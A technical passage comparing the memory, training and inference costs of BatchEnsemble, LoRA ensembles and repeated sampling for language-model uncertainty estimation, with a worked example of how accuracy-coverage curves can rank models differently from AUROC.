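Storing the vectors for a 10,000-token prompt takes 1.3 GB. Four ensemble members need 5.2 GB because each stores its own vectors. Four samples from one model can share the 1.3 GB and need separate storage only for their answers. For long documents, this difference is much larger than the 0.02 GB that BatchEnsemble adds in weights.

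### Training time

Each member of a LoRA ensemble needs its own training run. These runs are independent, so a team can do them in parallel on several processors and can add a member later without retraining the others.

BatchEnsemble trains all its members together, but additional members still require more computation. Wen and colleagues divided each batch among the members and trained for 50% more passes over the data to compensate. Giving every example to all four members instead quadruples the number of rows to process. Wen and colleagues point out that larger batches take almost no extra time on hardware with enough spare capacity, but fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on one processor may leave little capacity to spare.

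Repeated sampling can work with any model that generates text, including one a provider has just released. An ensemble with shared weights requires access to the model's weights and must be retrained whenever the base model changes.

### Time per answer

Arteaga and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble's speed only with that of repeated sampling and found BatchEnsemble faster. They show this in a graph but give no times in the text. The result is hard to generalize because the speed of both methods depends on how the software runs them.

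When a graphics processor generates text for one user, it spends much of its time reading weights from memory. At 700 GB per second, reading one copy of Mistral-7B would take about 21 milliseconds per token, and reading four separate copies would take 83. BatchEnsemble can stay close to 21 milliseconds because it reads the shared matrices once and applies them to all four members. A LoRA ensemble can also stay close to that time if the software applies the right adapter to each row of the batch, and repeated sampling can if the software generates all four samples in parallel.

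Repeated sampling can need less computation than BatchEnsemble. For a 500-token prompt and a five-token answer, a four-member BatchEnsemble processes both once per member, for a total of $4 \times 505 = 2{,}020$ tokens. Four samples from one model can share the prompt, which reduces the total to $500 + 4 \times 5 = 520$. Arteaga and colleagues describe their baseline as "repeated prompting", so it may have processed the prompt again for every sample. If it also ran the samples one after another, that would explain why it was slower.

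In this calculation, sampling has the advantage when answers are only a few tokens long. With a short prompt and a long answer, the two methods process similar numbers of tokens. A method that compares meanings, such as semantic entropy, also needs another model to group the samples, whereas Arteaga and colleagues' classifier uses only four entropies as input and takes almost no time. They suggest that BatchEnsemble could also be used to compute semantic entropy, saving time because it needs only one forward pass. But semantic entropy compares complete answers, so the ensemble would need one pass for every token, with each member generating its own answer.

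Reading the weights once for all ensemble members saves less time when many people use a system at once. A server that can process 64 rows together can answer 64 users with a single model but only 16 with a four-member ensemble.

The rescaling also takes some time. When Wen and colleagues ran BatchEnsemble on a small image network with one member per task, it needed 11% more computation than an ordinary network. The percentage increase should be far smaller for a large language model.

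Wang and colleagues claim that a large LoRA ensemble has almost the same computational overhead as the original model, which is true of storage and loading but not of the arithmetic needed to generate answers. One LLaMA-13b adapter loads in about 0.1 seconds, so the model and five adapters load in about 6.5 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for five full copies.

### Accuracy-coverage curves

A detector also withholds some right answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points, and a withheld answer scores zero. In the 1,000-question example, BatchEnsemble scores $567 - 433k$ without its detector and $386 - 139k$ with it. The detector helps only if $k$ is above about 0.62. If $k$ is above about 2.8, the score is negative even with the detector, so withholding every answer would score higher.

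A stricter threshold might rescue the system in that case by passing fewer, safer answers. Whether it would can't be worked out from one detection accuracy, but an accuracy-coverage curve shows it directly. To draw the curve, one sorts the $N$ answers from most to least certain, keeps a share $c$ of them (the coverage), and calculates the accuracy of those:

$$A(c) = \frac{\text{right answers among the } cN \text{ most certain}}{cN}$$

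At full coverage, $A(1)$ is the ordinary task accuracy $a$. A useful uncertainty score raises accuracy at lower coverage, but even a perfect score can't raise it above $a/c$, because the model has only $aN$ right answers. At 50% coverage on MMLU, the LoRA ensemble could therefore reach at most 89.2%, while BatchEnsemble could in principle reach 100%.

The curves of two models can cross. Suppose model A answers seven of ten questions correctly and model B answers five correctly. Model B is more certain of every right answer than of any wrong one. Model A's answers, from most to least certain, are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong.

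| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 75% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy at 100% coverage | 70% | 50% |

Model B is the better choice for a system that can pass half of its questions to a person, but model A is better if the system has to answer at least 80% of them. Choosing by AUROC alone would select model B in both situations.

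This way of judging uncertainty is common outside language models. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) argues that the most important test for a model that classifies patients is whether its predictions improve when it leaves out the uncertain ones, and treats good calibration as a secondary requirement. For language models, CVS Health's *BS Detector* demonstration plots accuracy at different thresholds of a combined confidence score. Manchingal and colleagues report one point on such a curve, the accuracy after discarding the least certain fifth of questions.

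A fair comparison would draw the curves on the same questions, include the single fine-tuned model scored by its own entropy, and report the time and memory each method used. If four BatchEnsemble members and one model had the same curve, the extra computation would have gained nothing. Arteaga and colleagues could draw most of these curves from the saved answers and uncertainty scores, without retraining any language models.
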